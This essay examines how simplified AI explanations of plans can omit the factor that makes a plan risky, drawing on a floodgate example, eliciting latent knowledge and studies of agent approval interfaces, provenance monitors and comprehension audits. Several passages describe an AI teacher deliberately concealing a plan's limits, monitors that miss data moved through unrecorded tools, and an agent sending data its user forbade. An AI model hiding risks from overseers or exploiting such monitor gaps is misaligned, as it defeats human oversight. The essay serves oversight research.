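# How to tell when a simplified explanation of an AI's plan leaves out what makes the plan risky

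## The problem: judging a plan through a model that may be incomplete

Human oversight of an AI system often requires a person to approve the system's plan before it acts. This works well when the person can read the plan and see what it would do, but less well when the plan has thousands of steps or depends on engineering the person has never studied. The person can then ask for a simpler explanation, either from the AI that wrote the plan or from another one. The AI that explains the plan is the *AI teacher*, the person deciding whether to approve it is the *learner*, and the simplified account of the plan and its setting is the *taught model*.

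The learner judges the plan using the model she was taught. If that model leaves out the feature that makes the plan risky, she can follow every step of the lesson, reason correctly, and still approve a plan she would have refused had she known about that feature. The problem is how she can discover the gap without already knowing what is missing.

Checking everything is not realistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve each action of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own) once the chain of actions grows long. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and how reversible an action is. The person deciding may see a summary, which can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns.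 Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give some small examples in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. An agent that drops incomplete records changes the population that an analysis describes. A task description that omits the rule for scoring unanswered questions may lack the one detail that reverses a ranking of AI models. Such choices can be reasonable, but users often never see them.

A model that teaches its user can do more than a summary can, because it can adapt to the person. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model learn about its user during a conversation and use what it learns to help the user understand the model, including concepts that humans may not yet have. They also acknowledge that the approach may give up completeness for interaction, which makes it less suitable where the stakes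 are high and the model may be deceptive.

### Lies-to-children

Leaving things out is a normal part of teaching. The scientist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart discussed the practice in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994). Simplified and often technically wrong explanations that give beginners somewhere to start have since become known as *lies-to-children*. For example, students first learn the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets, and later replace it with the orbitals of quantum mechanics. Their teachers do not mean to mislead them. *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, by Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which a helpful and knowledgeable teacher does best by teaching something false.

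Some teachers warn students about a model's limits before teaching it. In a 1986 lecture, the computer scientist Gerald Sussman compared the model he was about to teach to the equation V = IR, in which the voltage across a resistor is proportional to the current through it. Sussman said this is approximately true, but "if I put enough current through the resistor, it goes boom". His remark gives the equation a *validity limit*, a stated condition beyond which nobody should rely on the model. A student can calculate the current in a torch bulb without knowing this limit, but it may be the only thing that matters to someone deciding how much current to send through that resistor.

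Classroom simplifications also have a safeguard in later lessons, where the chemistry student eventually learns about orbitals. The learner deciding whether to approve a plan lacks that safeguard because she decides once, with the model she has.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, try to make the approval process distinguish harmless gaps in understanding from dangerous ones. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, they accept simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. They ask the decision-maker to keep a register of what she does not understand and to record whether her decision depends on understanding each item. If it does, she must close the gap, defer to someone whose understanding she has good grounds to trust, or decline to decide; otherwise, the gap can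 stay.

This is a sensible rule for gaps that she knows about. To find others, Barrett and colleagues suggest checking every claim, assumption and simplification in the safety argument against a fixed set of prompts, and treating unease as a reason to look harder. But this check starts from what the argument already includes, so it can miss a feature that was left out. Another of their prompts comes closer to catching such omissions: does the argument hold together only because someone has drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly?

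### When an omission is decisive

Suppose the harm H from a plan depends on a set of features x, which the taught model includes, and on a further feature z, which it lacks. The learner approves the plan if the expected harm is below a threshold T. Leaving out z is a *decisive omission* when

E[H | x] < T < E[H | x, z],

where z has the value that it has in reality. On the left stands the harm that the learner expects from the taught model, and on the right the harm that she would expect if she knew about z as well. The figure on the left is usually not a cautious average over everything that z might be. A learner who has never heard of z cannot average over it, so the taught model in effect sets z to some convenient value without mentioning it. (A missing safeguard can also make a good plan look too dangerous. That reverses a decision too, but the danger lies in wrongful approvals.)

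In an invented example, an AI system manages two reservoirs above a town and proposes a new schedule of water releases that keeps both fuller to save water for the summer. The schedule has a setting for every hour of the year, and nobody at the water authority can check it line by line. Fuller reservoirs have less room for a storm, so the town's safety now depends on the floodgates, one at each reservoir. The valley can carry the overflow from one reservoir but not from both. To keep the arithmetic simple, any year in which both gates fail counts as a flood.

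The AI teacher explains that each gate has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years. The official will accept any plan with a yearly flood risk below 0.001, or once in 1,000 years, so she approves this one.

The lesson did not mention the power supply. Both gates run off the same one, which fails with a probability of 0.005 a year, and without it neither gate opens. The town floods if the supply fails, or if the supply holds and both gates break down on their own:

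0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051.

That is about 50 times the figure in the lesson and five times the official's limit. If a flood counts as a harm of 1 and no flood as 0, these probabilities are also the expected harms, and the case meets the definition: 0.0001 < 0.001 < 0.0051.

The 1% was correct for each gate's own faults. The error was in multiplying the two risks, which is valid only if the gates fail independently. More detail about the gates would not have exposed this error. If the authority installed gates half as likely to fail, the risk given in the lesson would drop to 0.000025 while the real risk stayed at about 0.005, so the lesson would become more reassuring even though the town was hardly any safer. Even a large error doesn't always change the decision. Whether or not the model included the power supply, an official with a limit of 0.01 would have been right to approve the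 plan, and one with a limit of 0.00005 would have refused it.

Dam engineers are familiar with this problem. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Probability of Failure of Mechanical or Electrical Systems on Dam Gates* (2019), a chapter of American guidance on dam risk, notes that almost all dam gates in the world rely on some electrical service. For mechanical faults in single gates, it recommends the binomial distribution, which extends the multiplication above to any number of gates. It treats an electrical failure at the site separately, because that puts every gate out of service at once. Even so, according to Ballard and Lewin's *Reliability principles for spillway gates and bottom outlets* (2004), designers commonly add spare equipment to make gates reliable but less often consider failures with a common cause.

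A cause like this contributed to the failure of Tous Dam, near Valencia. The case study *Tous Dam (Spain, 1982)* attributes the failure mostly to a spillway that was too small. It could pass 250,000 cubic feet of water per second with all three gates open, and the flood may have peaked at 350,000. But the grid also lost power early in the storm, so the gates would not open. The only working generator on the site was under water before the engineer arrived at nine in the morning, and a flooded road delayed its replacement until about two in the afternoon, too late to help. The dam gave way shortly after seven that evening, and eight people died. The invented example is milder in that its power supply fails at random, whereas at Tous the power went out during the storm that filled the reservoir.

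### Why the lesson alone cannot settle the matter

Could the official have found the gap by studying the lesson harder? Take two possible worlds. In world A each gate has its own reliable power supply, and in world B they share the one described above. Suppose the teacher would give the same lesson L in both worlds, and the data D that the official can consult look the same in both. By Bayes' rule, her odds on world B after seeing the lesson and the data are

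P(B | L, D) / P(A | L, D) = [P(L, D | B) / P(L, D | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)].

The lesson and the data are equally likely in the two worlds, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 and her odds don't change. Nothing she computes from L and D can change them either. Checking the lesson for contradictions, rereading it, or taking a quiz on her understanding of it will give the same result in both worlds.

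Real data rarely match exactly, but they can come close enough. Suppose the official has 20 years of records, with no year in which both gates failed. The probability of that record is 0.998 in world A and 0.903 in world B. The record should lower her odds on a shared supply by only about a tenth, because a fault that occurs on average once in 200 years usually won't occur in a 20-year period.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes a closely related argument. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by these predictions. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same picture as one that tampers with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some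 form, or it could not predict the picture correctly. The task is therefore to train a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions about what the predictor represents.

Such training could produce two very different reporters. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two give identical answers on training cases simple enough for people to judge correctly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, describes a case where their answers differ. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has it and the camera shows a false picture. When asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes only in the first.

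An AI teacher whose lesson depends only on what the learner can already see is like the human simulator. However clear the lesson is, the learner can't find out about the power supply from it. She needs an answer that depends, in the right way, on what the teacher knows and she does not. One idea for the vault was to reward reporters whose answers vary more from case to case. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the picture, so its answers would vary without tracking the truth.

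Gaps in the taught model may also coincide with bad plans more often than chance would suggest. The vault's AI searches through many plans for ones whose predicted results look good to people, and a plan whose faults are off camera passes that search as easily as a sound one. The same could happen with the reservoirs. If the planning system searched for schedules that the official would approve based on the taught model, it would find that very full reservoirs barely reduce predicted safety, because the model has no term for the failure that makes them dangerous.

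The official can still make a useful check, but she has to go beyond the lesson by learning more of what the teacher knows, consulting another teacher, or running a real-world test. She could switch off the power one dry morning and see whether either gate moves. That would settle the question, but she needs a reason to think of it, and people often overlook what an explanation leaves out. An engineer who knew how dam gates get their power would have asked at once, because the lesson did not cover that and the engineer would have noticed.

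### Three checks and three causes

Three checks might give the official a reason to look at the power supply before she suspects it. She can require the teacher to state where its model stops being valid, and a good answer would be that the figures hold only while both gates have power. She can ask for the model's known *failure modes*, the specific ways in which it gives wrong answers, and the teacher should reply that the model understates the risk whenever a single fault can stop both gates. Or she can compare simplified accounts of the same plan from several independent AI teachers. If only some accounts include the power supply, she knows to investigate it. But teachers that learned from the same material may all leave out the same feature, a *shared omission*, and then their agreement will give her unwarranted confidence.

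How much a check can achieve depends on why the feature is missing. The teacher may have known about the power supply but judged it unimportant, which is an easy mistake because the supply fails half as often as either gate and so looks like the smallest risk. If so, a direct question may bring it out, unless the teacher leaves it out of the answer for the same reason.

A teacher that never saw the wiring plans can't name the shared supply, whatever anyone asks it. It may still be able to state what its own arithmetic assumes. It could say "This holds only if the gates fail independently" without any information about the wiring, and an alert official could then check whether they do. Without such an answer, she depends on a teacher with different information or on a test of the gates.

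Concealment is harder to deal with. If the teacher left out the supply because the official would have refused the plan, it also has a reason to hide the plan's limits and failure modes when she asks about them. It can answer with true but harmless caveats, which may make the lesson look more candid. A second teacher helps only if it knows about the supply and has no reason to hide it. The official hears the same lesson whether the teacher is careless, ignorant or dishonest, so she has to choose a check without knowing which it is.

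## Approval requests from AI agents: what reviewers miss when the history is left out

People who oversee AI agents seldom get an explanation as full as the lesson about the floodgates. Usually the agent pauses before an action with outside consequences and shows a short request, with buttons to approve or refuse it. The request is a very small taught model that covers the next step and leaves out everything that led up to it.

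In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied what reviewers miss when an approval request leaves out the agent's earlier steps. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and report the result to an outside auditor, with the instruction to send "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv, and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the rows the user wanted to hold back. To see this, the reviewer has to connect the attachment to the step that filled it, and that step to the original instruction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, to distinguish it from a local violation,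 such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one of four interfaces, with 20 assigned to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and the longest had 12 steps.

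The first interface was a conventional prompt that briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, held the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's instructions at the top and, just above the buttons, showed a short statement connecting the pending action to its history, with links to the relevant logged events. For the invoices, the statement read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether that broke the rules.

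| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

### More facts, or better-organized facts?

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log. Some of that drop came from general caution, since approvals of harmless requests also fell, but only by 4.2 points. The log added the user's instructions and the agent's history at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Some reviewers may have needed only a reminder of the instruction "summary totals only".

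The effect of organizing the facts is less certain. The ledger and the log contained the same information, but the ledger's users approved 8.3 points fewer unsafe requests. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues put the reduction at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger probably helped, though the data are compatible with no effect. It did save about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

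Even with the ledger, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests while evidence of the violation was on the screen. The ledger showed no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain a consequence that passes through several files. Thirty decisions are too few to settle the point, but reviewers most need a summary when the chain is long.

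The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and had not registered it in advance. Half of the requests were also unsafe, which is unrealistic. If one request in 100 broke the rules and people using the ledger behaved as the volunteers did, they would approve two or three of the ten unsafe requests in every 1,000 and refuse about 140 harmless ones. About 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistakes, and reviewers would probably start approving almost everything.

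### The verdict "unknown"

The ledger's statements were correct in the experiment, but in real use software would have to produce them, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do so. It records the agent's tool calls directly, instead of relying on the agent's description of them, and traces every file back to its sources. If the agent writes a file after reading three others, the monitor adds the history of all three to the new file's record, even if the agent copied nothing from them. This cautious rule keeps sensitive origins from dropping out of the record.

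Before a consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts. It first checks whether the record is complete enough to trace the action, and returns "unknown" if it isn't. If the record is complete enough, the monitor returns "violation" when the action's combined effect breaks the user's policy and "allowed" otherwise. Because the completeness check comes first, the monitor never treats a gap it detects as evidence of safety.

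In a test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. With an incomplete record of events, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and blocking every "unknown" action cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finished to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending "unknown" cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

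The verdict depends on what the record is expected to contain. Every file comes from somewhere, so the monitor can detect when a file's origin is missing. But if the agent moves data through a tool that the recorder doesn't cover, nothing appears to be missing, and the monitor may return "allowed". Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions guarantee nothing about unseen tools or unobserved side effects. A similar monitor for the reservoirs might require entries for water levels, storm forecasts and faults in each gate. It would detect a missing forecast, but it would detect that the power supply had been left out only if someone had put power on the list.

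Experiments with AI reviewers show how much such a list matters. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had language models review them. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can test a wrong answer that is on the page but has to think of a missing one first, which amounts to writing the key again. The same models were much better at judging whether a particular answer belonged.

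*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. AI judges were given the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note based on it. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below an intact version 79–94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When a fact was missing, they scored the note lower only 50–63% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). Performance improved when the AI listed the facts in the transcript before looking for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. People may not share this weakness to the same degree, since physicians in another study cited by the paper caught omissions about as often as outright errors.

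The transcript matters because someone who has only the note, or only the lesson about the floodgates, has nothing to draw the list from. Guessing at what might be missing isn't enough either, as *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found with AI reviewers of computer code. The researchers removed one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct code changes. Naming the missing piece raised the share of these omissions that GPT-4.1 caught from 53% to 100%, and the share that a much smaller model caught from 7% to 100%. In that test, the researchers knew what was missing. On 32 real code changes, they gave GPT-4.1 organized evidence that included possible omissions nobody had checked. It rejected 91% of the defective changes, but also 86% of the acceptable ones.

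### The experiment still to do

Hossain and colleagues say the necessary next study is one that shows reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether they notice. Testing incomplete summaries would most closely match the situation of the official at the water authority.

The outcome would depend on where reviewers could still find the missing fact. If the researchers cut the raw invoice rows from the ledger's statement but left them in the linked events, the study would measure whether people open the links. If they also cut the rows from the events, which is the situation the official faces, the screen would look the same as it does for a harmless file, and only a reviewer with outside knowledge or a habit of asking for the file itself could do better than guess.

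AI models have already taken a version of the easier test. Sun and colleagues deleted 484 conditions from the documents describing 100 software tasks but left the code, which still contained those conditions, unchanged. They then asked eight models which important behaviours in the code were missing from the documents. The best score was 0.558 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed conditions and false findings.

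### Plans that people approve without understanding them

Some agents present a whole plan for approval before they start, which gives the reviewer more information than a single request does. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten software practitioners described how they handle the plans that coding agents write. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the finished code line by line. Checking the result more closely than the plan can be sensible for software, but the official can't undo a flood.

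Reading a plan more closely doesn't always reveal what it leaves out. One practitioner described a plan that overlooked a network constraint recorded deep in another team's wiki. The constraint made part of the plan impossible, but a reviewer could not have learned of it from the plan itself. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Like the ignorant teacher in the reservoir example, the agent left out the constraint because it had never seen it.

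Felder and colleagues designed a planning tool, Waypoint, partly in response. It instructs the agent to disclose which code, documents and outside systems it inspected and which it could not reach. The agent must also show what each assumption rests on: evidence in the code, a named source, a test still to come, or only its own assertion. Before finishing, the agent rereads the draft for premises it used but didn't state. If the agent had listed the other team's wiki as out of reach, the developer would have known where to look. But an agent can't list a wiki it has no information about, so Waypoint's disclosures have the same limit as the "unknown" verdict.

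Sixteen developers then planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the standard planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, two coding agents. Reviewing and revising the plan, including the agent's revision time, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. The developers asked for tests or supporting evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times without it. They also felt more in control with Waypoint, and 15 of the 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. They were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two tools. With 16 people and three questions, the quiz could easily have missed a real improvement.

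Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had already seen something similar in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, when they tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the researchers' earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

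The Waypoint quiz could also miss decisive omissions because of how it was scored. Two of its questions were about the existing code and had the same answer key for every participant. The third asked how the plan handled a particular requirement, and the researchers scored it against the plan the participant had accepted. This is a fair test of whether people know their own plans, but if a plan overlooks a network constraint, an answer that also overlooks it gets full marks.

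### Would an examiner notice?

A more demanding examination might do better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes one for companies that use AI to do much of their AI research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study its code and records, and give the people responsible short notice to come and explain it without help from an AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had filled the gap in their understanding.

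The grading rules require people to do more than summarize their work. To get a passing grade on software, they must be able to explain its unusual cases and failure modes and identify its dependencies and assumptions. A fictional example shows how this might expose an incomplete understanding. A team has built software that tries many versions of an AI model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. The team's leader describes the design well. Then an auditor asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the leader says that the software excludes it from the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win, and the team fails the audit.

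The leader's account was clear and consistent, and no number of general questions would have exposed the gap in it. The gap came to light because the auditor asked about the right case and someone then checked the answer against the code.

The official, having learned the floodgate lesson perfectly, would pass if the auditor had prepared from the same lesson, because her answers would match the auditor's notes, including the wrong flood risk. An auditor who had read the wiring plans could ask what happens to the gates in a power cut, and the official would fail. An auditor who knew nothing about the wiring, but knew that risk calculations often go wrong by treating linked failures as separate, could ask what multiplying the two risks assumes, and then how the official knows that the gates fail independently. The official could only cite the lesson, which would be reason enough to check the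 site. So the auditor doesn't need to know the missing feature in advance, but does need some knowledge of what such models tend to leave out and a source of evidence other than the teacher.

The proposal lets auditors use AI while they prepare, provided they reach their own understanding of the plan. If they learn about the plan from the same AI that taught the official, they may miss whatever the official missed. Studying code and records also won't reveal a constraint that someone knows about but never recorded.

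Weak questioning would also undermine the proposal's statistics. If a fraction p of audits would end in failure, the chance of at least one failure among n randomly chosen audits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that when p is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. But p is the share of audits that expose a gap, which may be much smaller than the share of teams that have one. If a quarter of teams have a serious gap and auditors find it one time in five, p is only 5%, and a 99% chance takes 90 audits. If the auditors share the gap, p is zero and no number of audits will expose it.

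A pass would not mean the plan was safe, either. In a second fictional case, an engineer discards an odd test result for bad reasons, but can explain what happened and admits the weakness when questioned. The team passes because the rules treat errors of scientific judgment separately from failures to understand. An official who knew about the shared power supply but wrongly dismissed it might also pass.

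No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, and they point out that finding few gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed gaps in the staff's understanding. Auditing some people who had deliberately been taught an incomplete model would help to distinguish these two explanations.

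## A geometry lesson: why an honest teacher leaves things out

A teacher who knows about a feature and wants to help may still leave it out because it seems unimportant. In a 2026 mathematical defence of lies-to-children, Ham and colleagues worked out when that judgment is correct. Their model also helps explain how an honest teacher can omit the one thing a learner needed.

### Teaching with true examples only

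Earlier models of teaching did not allow for useful falsehoods. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes a teacher and a learner who reason about each other. The teacher knows the right answer and chooses the true examples that will most strengthen the learner's belief in it. The learner assumes that the teacher is trying to help and works out which answer would have led the teacher to choose these examples. Researchers call this approach *Bayesian pedagogy* because the learner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

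Shafto and colleagues tested the idea on 73 students with a game about a rectangle on a board. The teacher sees the rectangle and marks points inside or outside it, and the learner tries to draw it from the marks. Any point inside is a true example, but two opposite corners are the most informative pair. The 18 students who taught seemed to know this, since 87% of the inside points they marked were in the corners, after adjustment for area. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

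So a learner who trusts the teacher assumes that the rectangle ends where the examples end. An official who reasons this way, and whose lesson covers only the floodgates, will infer that nothing else matters.

### Three geometries and three statements

Ham and colleagues apply both the older model and their own to a toy problem in which space has one of three geometries. Euclidean space is flat, Riemannian space in this example is curved like the surface of a ball, and "general" space includes flat regions and regions curved in either direction. The teacher knows which geometry is correct and can make one statement about triangles, either that their angles add up to 180 degrees, to more than 180, or to less. Only "180" is true in Euclidean space, and only "more than 180" is true in Riemannian space. All three count as true in general space, because each holds somewhere.

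Suppose the learner initially considers each geometry equally likely and hears "180". A teacher in Euclidean space could truthfully say only "180", while a teacher in general geometry who picked true statements at random would say it a third of the time. The odds are therefore three to one that space is flat. A teacher in general geometry can foresee that "180" would mislead the learner, and will favour "less than 180", which fits no other geometry. In the simplest version of the model, one round of such reasoning raises the teacher's probability of saying "less than 180" from one-third to two-thirds. Further rounds raise it more, until each statement identifies one geometry.

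In the older model, the teacher never selects a false statement, however little the learner can absorb. The model therefore describes schools poorly, because they teach without qualification that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

### Mistakes against effort

Ham and colleagues' alternative draws on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much detail a compressed message can lose before the errors become too large. Their teacher chooses lessons that minimize

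λ × (expected cost of the learner's mistakes) + (information the learner must absorb).

The expected harm from mistakes is the harm of each wrong belief times the probability that the learner will hold it after the lesson, added up and averaged over the possible truths. The information term measures how far, on average, lessons move the learner's beliefs from where they started. It is zero if the teacher says the same thing whatever the truth is, because the learner can't tell from such a lesson which case is true. The number λ sets how much mistakes matter relative to effort. A low λ describes a learner who can absorb very little.

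The costs come from a table that Ham and colleagues made up to express an intuition, that oversimplifying does less harm than overgeneralizing:

| True geometry | Learner believes Euclidean | Learner believes Riemannian | Learner believes general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Riemannian | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| General | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

In their simulations, a teacher facing a tight limit says "180" in all three cases. This is false in Riemannian space, but it is still the best lesson available. As the limit relaxes, the teacher becomes more likely to say "more than 180" in both non-Euclidean cases. Ham and colleagues compare this to how courses commonly use Riemannian geometry to show that space need not be flat. With hardly any limit, the teacher makes only true statements, as in the older model.

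A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that the three geometries are equally likely and that each statement fully convinces the learner of one of them: "180" of Euclidean geometry, "more than 180" of Riemannian geometry and "less than 180" of general geometry. (In the simulations, the learner can remain unsure and the teacher can mix strategies.) The table compares four strategies, and the lowest total is best.

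| What the teacher says | Average mistake cost | Information, in bits | Total if λ = 2 | Total if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "180" | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Always "more than 180" | 0.87 | 0 | 1.73 | 8.67 |
| "180" if space is Euclidean, otherwise "more than 180" | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 2.92 |
| A different statement for each geometry | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

When λ is 2, preventing every mistake takes more effort than it is worth, so the teacher always says "180". When λ is 10, the teacher does best to tell the three cases apart.

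Under the tight limit, the learner hears the same lesson in every possible world. Likewise, the official at the water authority would have heard the same lesson whether or not the power supply was shared. This can happen even when the teacher knows the truth and has no wish to deceive.

### Both changes were necessary

Ham and colleagues changed the older model in two ways. The older model scores a lesson by how strongly the learner ends up believing the truth. All mistakes therefore count alike, and a false statement gets an infinite penalty because it rules the truth out. The table of mistake penalties replaces this rule and allows some errors to have small penalties.

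The older model also fixes in advance how often the teacher uses each statement overall. If each statement has to come up a third of the time, the teacher can't say "180" in every case, however well that would work. Ham and colleagues removed this requirement. They simulated all four combinations of old and new rules, and only the model with both changes ever taught something false.

These are simulations, and Ham and colleagues call their findings "only theoretical". They say future studies should test whether learners' limits lead human teachers to teach things that are not true. Some evidence suggests that people make a similar trade-off. In experiments reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), participants sent messages to help someone make a decision. When truth and usefulness conflicted, participants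 gave some weight to each instead of always putting one first.

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) tested seven language models on a game of the same type. Telling the models to reason step by step clearly increased the weight that four of them gave to usefulness, and often made the smaller models less truthful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout the version that let them choose freely among 30 messages. All seven models are now far out of date, and current ones may behave differently.

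### What the teacher thinks a mistake costs

Ham and colleagues wrote about good teaching, not risky plans, but their model suggests how an honest explanation of a risky plan could omit the risk. When a message is compressed, the measure of error determines which information gets priority, as Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) explain in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*. In a lesson, the table that rates how serious each mistake is sets those priorities. An honest teacher can therefore leave out something decisive simply because the table rates the resulting mistake as less serious than it is.

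In the geometry table, believing space is flat when it is curved has a penalty of 0.5. Suppose the learner is about to make a decision for which that mistake would be disastrous, so we raise both 0.5 entries to 10. If λ is still 2, always saying "180" goes from the best of the four strategies to the worst, with a total of 13.33. The best strategy is now to say "180" when space is Euclidean and "more than 180" otherwise. The learner can absorb no more than before, but the teacher now uses that capacity to tell her whether space is flat.

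Higher penalties don't always make the lesson more accurate. When λ is 0.5, the learner can absorb so little that the teacher has to make the same statement in every case. Once both entries exceed 1.3, that statement changes from "180" to "more than 180". The teacher then says something false whenever space is Euclidean, because the table penalizes that error less.

If both entries fall to zero instead, always saying "180" has a total of zero whatever λ is, so a more patient or capable learner would hear the same lesson. It therefore matters whether the AI teacher left out the power supply because the official had little time or because it considered the mistake harmless. A longer lesson might include the supply in the first case, but in the second it would probably just add detail about the gates.

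Thinking that the gates fail independently reverses the official's decision, but a teacher that measures mistakes by how much they worsen her predictions for a typical year could easily judge this one harmless. The power supply holds in 199 years out of 200, and in those years an official who makes the mistake will predict events about as well as one who doesn't.

A lesson that suits one decision can also mislead the listener in the next. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated game in which colours and shapes are worth points. A speaker who knows the point values sends one message, such as "circles are worth 2", to a listener who must choose among three objects. A speaker who sent true messages at random earned the listener an average of 0.54 points. A speaker who tailored the message to the listener's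 current choice earned 1.28 points, but told the truth only 36% of the time. Averaged over every choice the listener could face, the tailored messages earned 0.52 points, slightly less than the random true ones. When the same speaker planned for all nine objects in the game at once, 53% of the messages were true and this average rose to 0.95.

The official may be relying on an explanation meant for someone else's decision. A lesson designed for the staff who run the reservoirs day to day could serve them well and still be the wrong basis for approving the schedule.

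### What the learner could ask for

The official could therefore ask the AI teacher which decision it designed the lesson for. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) lists what a full answer would contain: the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the payoff of each action in each state. The paper values an explanation by how much it improves the expected payoff, so the same explanation can be valuable for one decision and useless for another. If the teacher said it designed the lesson for deciding when to open the gates, the official would know that the lesson was not meant for her decision.

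The official could also ask how much the teacher thought the omissions mattered. A useful answer might be that the lesson treats the gates as independent, which the teacher considered a minor simplification. The official knows that the town floods if both gates fail, so she could dispute that the simplification is minor and ask for a check of the assumption.

If the teacher can't say how heavily it weighs each kind of mistake, she could tell it to treat any mistake that might lead to a wrongful approval as 100 times as serious, ask for the lesson again and compare the two versions. Anything that appears only in the new version is something the teacher may have considered too minor to include before. An AI can rewrite a lesson in seconds, so this check would be quick. She may not know the right weights herself. For unclear decisions, Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend a worst-case analysis over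 a class of possible payoffs. She could similarly ask for several lessons, each based on a different set of weights.

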